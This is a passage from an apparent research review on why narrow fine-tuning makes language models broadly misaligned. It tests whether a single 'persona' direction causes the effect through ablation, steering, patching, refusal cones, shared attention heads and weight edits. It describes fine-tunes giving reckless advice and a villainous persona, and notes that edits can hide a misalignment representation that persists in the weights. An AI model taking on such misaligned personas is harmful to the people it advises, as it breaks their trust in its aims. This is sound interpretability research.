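The remaining misalignment has two plausible sources. The fine-tune may produce the same behaviour in other ways, such as through the coordinate t above. Or the ablation may be incomplete, because later layers can write the direction back. Suppose the layers up to 30 write 4 to u and the layers after that write another 3. Ablation at layer 30 removes the 4, but the 3 remains, which is above the threshold of 2. Nadaf's data cannot separate these explanations. Drake and Eberstadt found a larger effect when they ablated every layer, as we would expect if later layers were writing the direction back, but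 the loss of coherence makes that result hard to interpret.

If removing one of these directions only partly reduces the behavior, that is evidence against treating the direction as the whole character. The character could still be unified, since it could act through several directions at once.

### Keeping the direction out of training

Nadaf ablated the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning. Each time the model processed a training example, the component of each activation in that subspace was removed at layers 18, 24 and 30. This also blocks the part of the training signal that would train earlier layers to write to the subspace. Nadaf turned the ablation off before testing, so the test measures what the weights had learned.

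The fine-tunes trained this way gave no misaligned answers out of 2,100 across three training runs. Ordinary fine-tunes gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, and fine-tunes trained with a random subspace of the same rank removed did so 27.5% of the time. The first group's rate was also zero at every checkpoint during training and when Nadaf trained on extreme sports data instead. After a second pass through the data, it was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary training.

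The subspace might overlap with the direction for ordinary assistant behaviour, so removing it could work by changing how much the model behaves like an assistant. When Nadaf took the assistant component out of the subspace and repeated the experiment, the rate was still 0.0%.

However, the models also failed to learn what they were trained to do. Nadaf's measure of "narrow adherence", the rate at which a model gives the trained kind of bad advice on questions close to its training data, fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf had set the maximum acceptable drop at 0.05 in advance. The original Qwen model doesn't give reckless financial advice either, and it is not broadly misaligned. The ablation may simply have stopped the models from learning to give bad advice, which would leave nothing to generalize into broader misalignment.

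The adherence score can't show whether that happened. It uses the same alignment scale as the main result, with a threshold of 50 instead of 30, so anything that makes all answers look well aligned will drive it to zero. A model trained on good advice kept a perfect score under the same ablation, but that would also happen if the ablation made all answers look well aligned. The subspace may be needed for reckless advice on any subject, or the model may have lost its ability to represent a bad character at all.

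Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar experiment with a better measure of the narrow lesson, because the security of code is separate from the alignment of prose. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA while ablating one misalignment direction in the late layers, then switched the ablation off. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% after training with a random direction ablated. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% for the control. This is better evidence that blocking a direction can limit the spread of misalignment without erasing the narrow lesson, but it comes from a single training run, and the reduction is far from complete.

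Training may use the direction because it is an easy way to fit the data when LoRA has little room to learn the task properly. Before fine-tuning, moving the model's activations along the direction lowered the training error on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so much of the benefit is unrelated to vulnerabilities.

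Evidence that u is necessary during training supports the third premise but not the fourth. If training cannot use u, it cannot give u a single latent cause, as in model A, or separate detectors, as in model B. Both models therefore come out safe.

### Pushing against the direction during training

Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model away from a misalignment direction during training made the finished model more misaligned, the opposite of what we would expect if the direction governed misalignment. They fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of the direction from its activations. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. A weaker push, tried in one run, gave 37.8%. Random directions of the same size gave 15.5% to 19.4%, so the increase is not a general effect of disturbing the model.

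This counts against a simple one-direction account, in which less of the direction during training means less misalignment afterwards. The outcome depends on how the weights change in response to the push. Suppose the model fits the bad advice best when u = 4. If the researcher subtracts 4 throughout training, the model has to produce 8 for u to end up at 4. When the subtraction stops, u is 8.

| Intervention during training | What the model learns to write | u once the intervention stops |
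|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Subtract 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Add 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate u | Nothing, because writing to u has no effect | 0 |

The same arithmetic explains why the reversal doesn't contradict Nadaf's result. Subtracting the direction during fine-tuning trains the model to produce more of it, whereas ablation removes whatever the model produces. The arithmetic also fits earlier work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that adding a trait's direction during fine-tuning kept models from acquiring the trait. Drake and Eberstadt describe that work as the mirror image of their own.

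So a one-direction account is consistent with the reversal if it allows for compensation. Drake and Eberstadt argue against any such account because steering towards the direction while fine-tuning on insecure code produced no more misalignment than a random control. But compensation predicts the same result, since fine-tuning doesn't push the model to learn a direction that steering already supplies.

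They also tested a 32-billion-parameter medical fine-tune by keeping only the largest components of its weight change. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more components and approached its full rate only when they kept many. The change is therefore spread widely through the weights. This doesn't rule out a single direction in the activations, because many small weight changes could all contribute to it.

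The reversal is also complicated as evidence for a unified character because the subtraction applies to every token of every example, whatever the topic, and the easiest way for the model to compensate may be to add the direction everywhere. Such an experiment could make the model's misalignment less dependent on context than ordinary fine-tuning would.

### Acting on the weights instead

Nadaf also tried blocking the subspace in the weights. During training, a filter removed any part of each update that would have changed what the model writes along the subspace. With the filter, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it, and the model learned the narrow task about equally well either way.

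This could happen because the original model already has weights that write the direction in some circumstances, and fine-tuning could change what activates them instead of building new machinery. Suppose a component writes u = 4 whenever an earlier signal is on. Training can turn that signal on more often without changing what the component writes in response. Nadaf similarly concludes that the model reads the subspace directly, but that fine-tuning creates the misalignment through weight changes that mostly point in other directions.

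The weight results can't be compared exactly with the activation results, because seven kinds of weight matrix were trained in the activation experiments and only two in the weight experiments. Each result therefore has to be compared with its own control. When Nadaf reversed the filter and kept only changes along the subspace, misalignment was 11.5% and narrow adherence fell to 0.507. This suggests that changes along the subspace can produce some misalignment, although they don't seem to be necessary for it.

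Editing the weights after training also failed, in three different attempts:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate a standing bad disposition from the ability to portray a bad author, and remove only the disposition | The ability fell at least as much as the disposition |
| Subtract the persona component from the fine-tune's weight change | No useful reduction, since the component made up only 0.3% of the change |
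| Remove the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream | Misalignment returned at the same injected dose as before the edit |

After the third edit, Nadaf extracted the subspace again and found about 97% of it in the part of activation space that the edit was meant to clear. Other weights could evidently still write there. A developer who tested only the edited model's ordinary answers might have concluded that the edit had removed the representation.

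A different weight edit might still work. All three failed edits used the same rough translation from an activation direction to a weight change, and Nadaf says that translation overlaps with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance. Nadaf also measured the edits' effects by comparing the probabilities of prepared good and bad answers, without having a judge score newly generated answers.

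A constraint based on the actual weight changes in fine-tunes did better. Nadaf took three published fine-tunes, found the output directions where their weight changes were concentrated, and prevented a new fine-tune from writing to those directions. This moved the probabilities towards aligned answers 3.6 times as far as a random constraint did, although the statistical evidence was borderline. It also seriously damaged the model's ability to portray a competent bad author on request, lowering its score from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint left the score at 9.56. This damage makes it more plausible that Nadaf's activation ablation prevented misalignment by removing the ability to represent bad characters.

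### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a direction that passes these tests need not be the one the model uses. Suppose the output depends only on the first coordinate of an activation. Adding (3, 0) to the activation (1, 2) gives (4, 2), and adding (3, 5) gives (4, 7). The output reads 4 both times, and the two vectors will act alike at every strength and on every activation. Yet their cosine similarity is

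(3 × 3 + 0 × 5) / (3 × √34) = 0.51

The second coordinate of (3, 5) has no effect, like the vector v₀ in Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument, which the sensitivity matrix J sends to zero. All such vectors form the null space of J, which has d − rank(J) dimensions for an activation of width d. If the rank is even one less than d, infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that real models have a huge null space, because activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in a Llama model. But if each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts cannot span more than 200 dimensions in any model. And as they acknowledge, a direction along which activations vary little may still affect the output.

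The paper's own measurements show that supposedly inert perpendicular components do change the output. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering for formality moved the scores of possible next tokens by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by a further 40.9. A classifier's rating of the text's formality stayed nearly the same. The experiments therefore show that different vectors can give similar trait scores, which is a weaker result than identical outputs. This result still applies to emergent misalignment, because researchers usually judge a direction there by the percentage of misaligned answers.

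Non-uniqueness also weakens comparisons between fine-tunes, because the cosine between two directions can be a poor guide to whether they have similar effects. In the toy model, where only the first coordinate affects the output, (3, 0) and (3, 5) have the same effect despite a cosine of 0.51, while (3, 50) and (−3, 50) have opposite effects despite a cosine of 0.99.

Ablation can distinguish vectors that steering cannot. Suppose the activation is (4, 0) and the output is its first coordinate, 4. Ablating (3, 0) removes the first coordinate, so the output falls to 0. Ablating (3, 5) leaves (2.94, −1.76), so the output is still 2.94. A direction that works for both steering and ablation is therefore a better candidate than one that works only for steering. In Nadaf's experiments, though, the injection and ablation tests measured slightly different things, because injection used one direction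 per layer and ablation removed up to four.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also succeed through a part of the network that plays no role in normal operation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens in activation patching, which copies all or part of an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. If the output changes as expected, researchers often conclude that the copied part carries the relevant information.

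Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is disconnected, meaning that it differs between prompts A and B but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts. The activation is (4, 0) on prompt A and (0, 0) on prompt B.

Now a researcher patches along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two. The projection on v is 4/√2 for A and 0 for B. Giving B the projection from A produces

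(0, 0) + (4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2)

The output is now 2, even though the difference between A and B normally doesn't affect it. The difference in projection came from the disconnected coordinate, and patching along v turned half of it into movement along the dormant coordinate. Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a task where a model chooses which of two names completes a sentence. A method trained to find an effective direction found one in a layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task.

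That direction was inside an MLP layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately. The layer's hidden activations affect the rest of the model only through one matrix, which maps them into the narrower residual stream. Because the residual stream is narrower, many directions in the hidden activations have no effect on the matrix's output, and any of them could supply the disconnected part. A direction in the residual stream is disconnected only if it has no effect on any later component, which is a much stricter condition. Makelov and colleagues also found a residual-stream direction for the same information about names, and further experiments on the model's components confirmed its role. They conclude that patching in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

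This is somewhat reassuring, since the misalignment directions here are in the residual stream. But steering can activate dormant pathways more easily than patching can, because adding a purely dormant direction is enough to change the output, with no disconnected part needed. Nadaf's injection and Drake and Eberstadt's transplant could both work this way.

Ablation helps to rule that out, because removing a direction along which the activations are close to zero changes almost nothing. The reductions in finished fine-tunes show that their activations extend along the directions. A mixed direction could still mislead. If a fine-tune has the activation (4, 0), ablating v gives (2, −2), and the output falls by 2 because the dormant coordinate has dropped below zero. If that coordinate controls misbehaviour, the researcher would see an improvement and wrongly conclude that the model had been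 using v.

### When a part does more than the whole

Copying the entire activation is one way to catch such effects. In the patching example, replacing B's activation with A's gives (4, 0), and the output stays at 0. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose this method as the standard reference because it transfers everything the model has computed at that point and doesn't require choosing a direction.

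In published results, methods that learn which part of a state to copy often change the output more than copying the whole state does, which is puzzling. On one benchmark, distributed alignment search, a popular method of this kind, typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state.

Their explanation is that some other part must pull the output back. Let Δ be the difference between two activations and w the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. To a first approximation, copying along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

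(w·d)(d·Δ)

and the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole difference changes the output by 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and the perpendicular direction by −0.207. The larger effect does not mean that the halfway direction represents the information better. The difference lies entirely along (1, 0), and copying along (1, 0) gives exactly 1.

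A method that rewards larger effects will select directions like the halfway one. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models by training distributed alignment search for different goals. When they trained it to match the effect of the whole state instead of maximising the desired output, most of the excess disappeared. The method also found effects at thousands of places inside the models where copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. All of these places were in the residual stream, so working there does not fully prevent the problem.

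Differences of means did much better. They have the same effect as the whole state under simplified conditions, where every pair of inputs differs along the same line, and they usually came close in the experiments. This supports Drake and Eberstadt's method of finding directions, which, like Nadaf's, doesn't use information about how well a direction works. But Wang and colleagues chose their ten features from a thousand candidates by how strongly each one caused misalignment, which may favour features with inflated effects.

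It is uncertain how much of this applies to emergent misalignment, because Tanyel and Ayvaz studied copying between inputs and did not test steering or ablation. Researchers also disagree about what a dormant effect means. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Wu and colleagues, replying to Makelov and colleagues, argued that such effects can reveal real causal structure that is normally latent. A dormant route to misbehaviour is a real vulnerability for a developer worried about what an attacker could make a model do, but it is not evidence that fine-tuning used that route.

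### Which control answers which doubt

A matched control repeats an intervention with one thing changed, so it can answer only the doubt that the change addresses.

| Doubt | Control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Any push of this size would cause misalignment | Add a random vector of equal length | Nadaf and Drake and Eberstadt both found much smaller effects |
| Any meaningful direction would do it | Add a direction for an unrelated concept | Drake and Eberstadt found no effect for sentiment |
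| Removing any few dimensions would make the model safe | Remove a random subspace of equal rank | Nadaf found almost no change |
| Removing anything the model relies on would make it safe | Remove an unrelated subspace that holds as much of the activations | Nadaf did not run it |
| The model never learned the narrow task | Test that task on a separate scale | Drake and Eberstadt found the skill mostly intact |
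| The direction works through a dormant pathway | Replace the whole state | Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for other tasks |

Nadaf did not test the effect of removing four directions that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace, but for something else, such as style or topic. This missing control matters most for interpreting the fall in misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. A random subspace of rank 4 in 5,120 dimensions contains on average 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length. Removing it barely disturbs the model, which would explain why misalignment stayed at 27.5%. The persona subspace contains a much larger share. If removing the style or topic directions also eliminated misalignment, the fall to 0.0% would provide little evidence about personas.

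Nadaf also drew only one random subspace and used it for all three training runs. The runs show that the result doesn't depend on chance events in training, but they don't show whether it depends on the draw. Drake and Eberstadt used a new random direction for each run in their training-time steering experiment, so their reversal is less likely to come from an unlucky draw. Li and colleagues found that removing another fine-tune's direction can raise misalignment, which suggests that removing directions a model uses can have large side effects.

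The most useful additional experiment for identifying the normal route to misalignment would compare a fine-tune with the original model. A researcher would run both on the same text and, at one layer, replace all of the fine-tune's activations with the original's. The resulting drop in misalignment would show how much of it depends on everything fine-tuning changed up to that layer. The researcher would then replace only the projection on the shared direction. If this removed most of the misalignment that the full replacement removed, the direction would be a good candidate for the normal route. If it removed more than the full replacement did, some of the improvement would have to come from the intervention itself.

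## Shared machinery behind different behaviours and characters

Under the fourth premise, if one representation of a character causes the misbehaviour everywhere, the model has one character. This is false if distinct policies, or even distinct characters, can use the same internal parts, as the three detectors in toy model B do. That model is invented, so we need to know whether real networks ever work this way. The best-studied comparison is refusal, in which a chat model declines a request.

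### Many kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, largely controlled whether the model refused. Adding this direction made the model refuse harmless requests too.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a more complicated structure. Instead of subtracting averages, they adjusted a vector step by step until it controlled refusal with little effect on ordinary answers. They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

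r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the vectors b are perpendicular to each other and no λ is negative. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−1, 0). In a refusal cone, all of these directions control refusal, even b₁ and b₂, whose cosine similarity is 0. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension rose, especially in small models.

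Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction could weaken the model's representation of another perpendicular to it. They therefore searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the model's representation of the others, and found several that still affected refusal. This independence is better evidence for separate mechanisms than low cosine similarity. However, they optimised every direction for the same target responses, and a search for effective directions can find some that the model rarely uses.

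Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, assembled 11 sets of prompts, each giving a model a different reason to decline. The sets included requests for help with crimes, questions too vague to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as human. They used the difference of means to compute a direction for each set. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled those for vague or impossible requests.

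Yet steering with any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, all of them raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on harmless ones. Rates this close to 100% could hide real differences, but Joad and colleagues saw much the same trade-off with weaker steering. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. The one from questions that treat the model as human led to refusals that stressed that it is an AI, while the one from incomplete requests led to brief expressions of confusion.

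Sparse autoencoder features suggest why different refusal directions can have similar effects on the refusal rate but produce different wording. A small core of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, while a longer list accompanied particular styles or subjects. In a simplified example where the first coordinate of an activation represents the core and the other two represent styles, two refusal directions might be (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. If only the first coordinate determines whether the model refuses, both directions change the refusal rate equally but produce different wording. Ablation separated the real directions more clearly than steering did, since removing the direction for safety refusals left many refusals of vague or impossible requests in place.

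A behaviour that can be adjusted along one direction can therefore depend on several representations. A model may decline one request because it is harmful and another because it lacks information. These refusals come from different conditional policies that share part of their implementation, which is no reason to think that a single state causes all of the model's refusals.

Refusal is an imperfect comparison because developers deliberately train models to refuse many kinds of request, whereas emergent misalignment spreads from narrow data. The refusal results show that networks can have this structure, but misaligned fine-tunes may not. They also give another reason not to infer separate mechanisms from a low cosine similarity.

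### Opposed characters with a common preference direction

All those refusals come from the same helpful assistant. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked whether characters with quite different aims also share representations. They repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks and recorded which one it chose to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a score that is higher the more the model prefers it. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts a task's utility from the activation x at the end of the prompt:

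predicted utility = w·x + b

The direction w is the "preference vector". A probe trained on 4,000 tasks, with the model in its default Assistant role, predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87.

The researchers then prompted the model to play six other characters: a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian, a strategist who wants power, an AI that believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, but the Assistant's probe, applied to the activations of the model playing Kross, predicted his utilities with a correlation of +0.243. A probe that could detect only what the Assistant likes should have done about as badly as the Assistant's own utilities. In all 42 pairings of one character's probe with another character, the probe predicted the second character's utilities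 better than the first character's utilities did.

A correlation of 0.243 is modest, and the probes stayed biased towards the characters they were trained on. Excluding the Assistant, the probes' predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the training character's utilities and 0.43 with the tested character's. The characters therefore seem to share some, but not all, of their machinery for preferences.

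Steering gave a stronger result. Gilg and colleagues added the Assistant's preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Across the six prompted characters, the probability of choosing a task was about 5% when they steered against it and about 95% when they steered towards it. Steering could even make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one.

To see why this matters for the fourth premise, suppose the model chooses whichever task has the higher projection on the preference vector.

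| Character and steering | Write a safety manual | Write a threatening letter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, none | 3 | −2 | Manual |
| Kross, none | −2 | 3 | Letter |
| Assistant, 3 towards the letter and 3 away from the manual | 0 | 1 | Letter |
| Kross, 3 towards the manual and 3 away from the letter | 1 | 0 | Manual |

The same direction controls both characters' choices, even though their preferences are opposite. The characters differ in which tasks have a high projection onto that direction, and the direction alone does not contain this information. So finding the same direction in two contexts cannot establish that the model has the same character in both.

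In open conversation, the effect of adding the preference vector also depended on which character the model was already playing. It raised a judge's average rating of how evil Kross was from 3.14 to 4.9, but the Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale.

A preference vector can fairly be distinguished from the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o (feature 10), because the vector is general-purpose, while the feature makes even the ordinary assistant villainous. But if the argument relies on this distinction, its fourth premise depends on a much stronger version of the first, in which the direction represents one character so specifically that no other character could use it. Feature 10 doesn't meet that standard, because it is active in misaligned fine-tunes that misbehave in different ways.

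The evidence for shared preferences is also weaker for characters learned in fine-tuning. In LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's probe beat the baseline in all 11 comparisons. One comparison involved a misaligned variant. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's utilities but 0.25 with the probe's predictions. Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, partly on bad medical and financial advice. The predictions of the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and those of the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's utilities.

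They conclude that fine-tuning may have created a partly separate preference structure. But their figures for prompted characters come from Gemma, so the difference could be due to the model rather than the training. The sadist's preferences by topic are also roughly the reverse of the Assistant's, so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences might have scored well below zero. If fine-tuning tends to create separate structures for different characters, a shared direction would be better evidence of a shared character than the prompting experiments suggest.

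The characters also don't need this particular direction. Removing it from Gemma left 98–99% of the Assistant's choices unchanged, so the model can evidently choose in other ways. The probes for the seven characters had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, even though they successfully predicted other characters' choices.

### Characters built from common parts

Danilov and colleagues found similar evidence in the features of Gemma-3-4B. Among the features that passed their filters, the number shared by the Assistant, the janitor, the teacher, the robot and the dog fell from 24 in an early layer to 20 in a middle layer and 9 in a later one. The early features mostly concern the kind of speaker the model is about to write as, while later ones add a particular character's subjects and manner.

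One early feature works almost like a switch between these two kinds of speaker. It was active in about 8% of the Assistant's samples, at least 90% of each role's samples, and all of the stories that users requested. Together with a related feature, it affects whether the model writes as a character or as an assistant trying to play one. Someone who compared the dog with the robot would find the feature active in both and could change both by steering it, but that wouldn't make them the same character.

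*Where is the Mind?* proposes that several persona vectors form a space and that a persona is a stable region of this space. Under this definition, different personas can share a direction. Suppose one axis measures malice and another flattery. A bully might be at (3, 0) and a charming swindler at (3, 3). Both have a projection of 3 on malice, so that direction alone can't distinguish them. On this account, a shared direction gives only one coordinate of a character.

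A direction might also measure different things for different characters. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) compared representations of more than 9,000 common words when models adopted liberal and conservative personas. They found that the personas changed how the representations related to one another. With the personas, probes for truth and morality that had been trained without one gave politically slanted ratings of controversial statements.

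By contrast, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that playing historical figures left models' representations of truth largely unchanged, even when the models' answers matched the figures' beliefs. Training a character more deeply began to change those representations, most clearly in larger models. These findings are compatible, since disputed political claims may be easier to reinterpret than established facts. Researchers studying misaligned fine-tunes should therefore check that a direction has the same meaning in each context before treating a high projection as the same state.

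### Attention heads shared by three fine-tunes

Haseeb and Tahir looked for the components that write activation directions, which show what a model represents. They studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones and add their results to the residual stream. They used three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 16 heads in each of its 36 layers. The training data were harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

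To measure one head's contribution, they ran the original model on a prompt, replaced that head's output with the same head's output from a fine-tuned model, and recorded how much this raised the cosine similarity between the layer 23 activation and the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. They did this for all 368 heads in the preceding layers and averaged the results over 50 prompts. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, ranked among the top five in every fine-tune.

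If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001. As with the shared directions, a model fine-tuned on good advice would provide a stricter comparison, because some heads may contribute strongly to almost any change in how the model gives advice.

Haseeb and Tahir next restored each model's top five heads to their original outputs while it wrote its answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

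| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall, so the heads contribute to misaligned answers. The smaller effect in the medical model also fits the tracing results. Giving the original model all five heads from the medical fine-tune reproduced about 22% of that fine-tune's shift towards its direction, compared with 48% for finance and 52% for sports.

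All these rates come from nine test prompts, with 16 answers to each. In the medical model, restoring the top heads lowered misalignment by 10.6 percentage points more than restoring random heads, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 20.2. The financial and sports results are much clearer, but nine prompts are too few to show how widely any of the three results applies.

The three shared heads are also partly interchangeable between fine-tunes. Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tune to another and measured the receiving model's preference for prepared misaligned answers over aligned ones. They scaled the results so that 0 is the effect of the original model's heads and 1 is the effect of the receiving model's own heads. The average effect ranged from 0.59, when medical outputs replaced financial ones, to 1.19, when sports outputs replaced medical ones.

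Results for individual prompts varied widely around those averages, from 0.02 to 1.53 when the medical outputs were put into the sports model. The prepared answers all came from the medical model, which may have favoured that model's style. A head's output also depends on what the earlier layers computed, so interchangeable outputs don't prove that fine-tuning changed the heads themselves in the same way.

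Both explanations of emergent misalignment predict these results. If the fine-tunes have unified characters, the shared heads could pass a single latent variable to the later layers, whereas with separate policies they could collect the outputs of several detectors. In either case, restoring the heads would reduce misalignment, and another model's head outputs could replace theirs whenever the two had similar effects on later layers.

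A better test would identify which earlier components drive the shared heads when a single misaligned fine-tune answers medical, financial and sports questions. The top-five heads that the three fine-tunes do not share may be a good place to start looking for differences.

### Overlapping changes to the weights

Other researchers have looked for a common mechanism in the weights. Li and colleagues cite Arturi and colleagues (2025) for a search for parameter subspaces behind emergent misalignment. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, went down to individual weights. They score a weight W by multiplying it by g, the gradient of the model's error on a given answer:

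score = W × g

If W is 0.5 and g is −0.4, the score is −0.2, so setting W to zero would increase the error by about 0.2. The weight therefore helps the model produce that answer.

They used this score to find weights that support the answers of models trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice. They excluded weights important for ordinary tasks, set the rest of the selected weights to zero in the original model, and then fine-tuned it. This reduced emergent misalignment in all three domains, and the weights selected from one domain often reduced it in another. Removing random weights had no such effect.

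This is better evidence than Nadaf's ablation during training because the models still learned the narrow behaviour, whereas Nadaf's model also failed to learn the bad advice. Broad misalignment seems to depend partly on machinery that is common to several datasets and is not needed to learn the narrow behaviour.

But a shared mechanism is not necessarily a character. Orgad and colleagues used the same method to study how models comply with harmful requests. Removing weights selected using malware requests also reduced the model's ability to produce hate speech or instructions for physical harm. The user asks for the harmful text in these cases, so a single malicious disposition isn't needed to explain the result. Removing the weights for harmful compliance did not reduce emergent misalignment, which suggests that the two kinds of harmful output depend on different parts of the model.

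Any claim about overlapping weight changes also needs a suitable baseline. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the 16 main directions in which two fine-tunes change each weight matrix. It measures overlap with the average squared cosine, which Nadaf also used for activation subspaces. A value of 1 means the two sets of directions span the same subspace.

| Model | Comparison | Overlap |
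|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | Same data, different random seeds | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Different data | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Fine-tune and random subspace | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Same preference data, different random seeds | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Preference data and the same data with preferences swapped | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Fine-tune and random subspace | 0.04 |

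Even fine-tunes on different, ordinary data overlap about six times as much as expected by chance. Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and makes one answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers trains the model in the opposite direction, yet the two updates overlap almost as much as those from two runs with the same preferences. The measure ignores the sign of a change, so it can show where training changed the model but not what the model learned.

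LoRA fine-tunes may share directions even when their tasks have little in common. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) examined 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task, and found that 16 or fewer directions captured most of the information in every layer. Two misaligned fine-tunes could therefore overlap heavily simply because both are LoRA fine-tunes of the same model.

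Some overlap seems specific to harmful data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) measures how far fine-tuning changes two small models within a subspace important for their alignment. In full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice produced patterns similar to those from openly harmful data, while harmless datasets overlapped much less. But Betley and colleagues found that training a model to comply with harmful requests did not cause emergent misalignment. The overlap may therefore reflect a general loss of safety training, which could happen with or without a new character.

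The training method also affects the weight changes. Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA training on insecure code concentrated its weight changes along an existing misalignment direction at 3.7 times the chance rate, whereas full fine-tuning spread its changes more widely. The concentration declined as they increased the LoRA rank. Haseeb and Tahir used only LoRA, so their fine-tunes may share heads partly because low-rank training makes models more likely to reuse existing machinery.

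## Narrow solutions, triggers and context

The heads and weights that misaligned fine-tunes share could carry the output of one internal state or of several detectors. Researchers have to look at what raises the model's projection on the shared direction to tell which is the case. A model might also learn a bad behaviour through a rule that doesn't use the direction at all.

### Insecure code without broad misalignment

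Drake and Eberstadt found a model that learned a bad behaviour without using the direction. In their insecure-code experiment, the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time after LoRA and 0.34% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the rates were 1.84% and 0.06%. The difference appeared in four training runs for each method. Even with different learning rates and up to three passes through the data, at most 1.6% of the fully fine-tuned model's coherent prose answers were misaligned.

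Full fine-tuning did teach the task. The rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% after 11 training steps to 13.9% after 67, and the average security score of the model's code fell from 77 to the low 30s. Broad misalignment stayed at or below 0.75% at every checkpoint, so the model doesn't seem to have become broadly misaligned and then recovered.

The activations show a similar contrast. The shift caused by fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of +0.11 with the misalignment direction after LoRA and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. The negative value is not specific to insecure code, because full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the chat model away from the direction, by about the same amount on average. The positive value is slightly inflated, because Drake and Eberstadt computed the direction from LoRA fine-tunes. Still, the fully fine-tuned model evidently learned to write insecure code without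 raising its projection on the direction.

Both methods also moved the chat model's activations far back towards the base model, whether the code was secure or insecure. The fully fine-tuned models' activations moved as far as any others, yet these models still behaved well on general questions. So in this model, losing some of the original assistant training is not enough to cause emergent misalignment.

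The rank of the LoRA addition matters too. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the insecure-code training at four ranks.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

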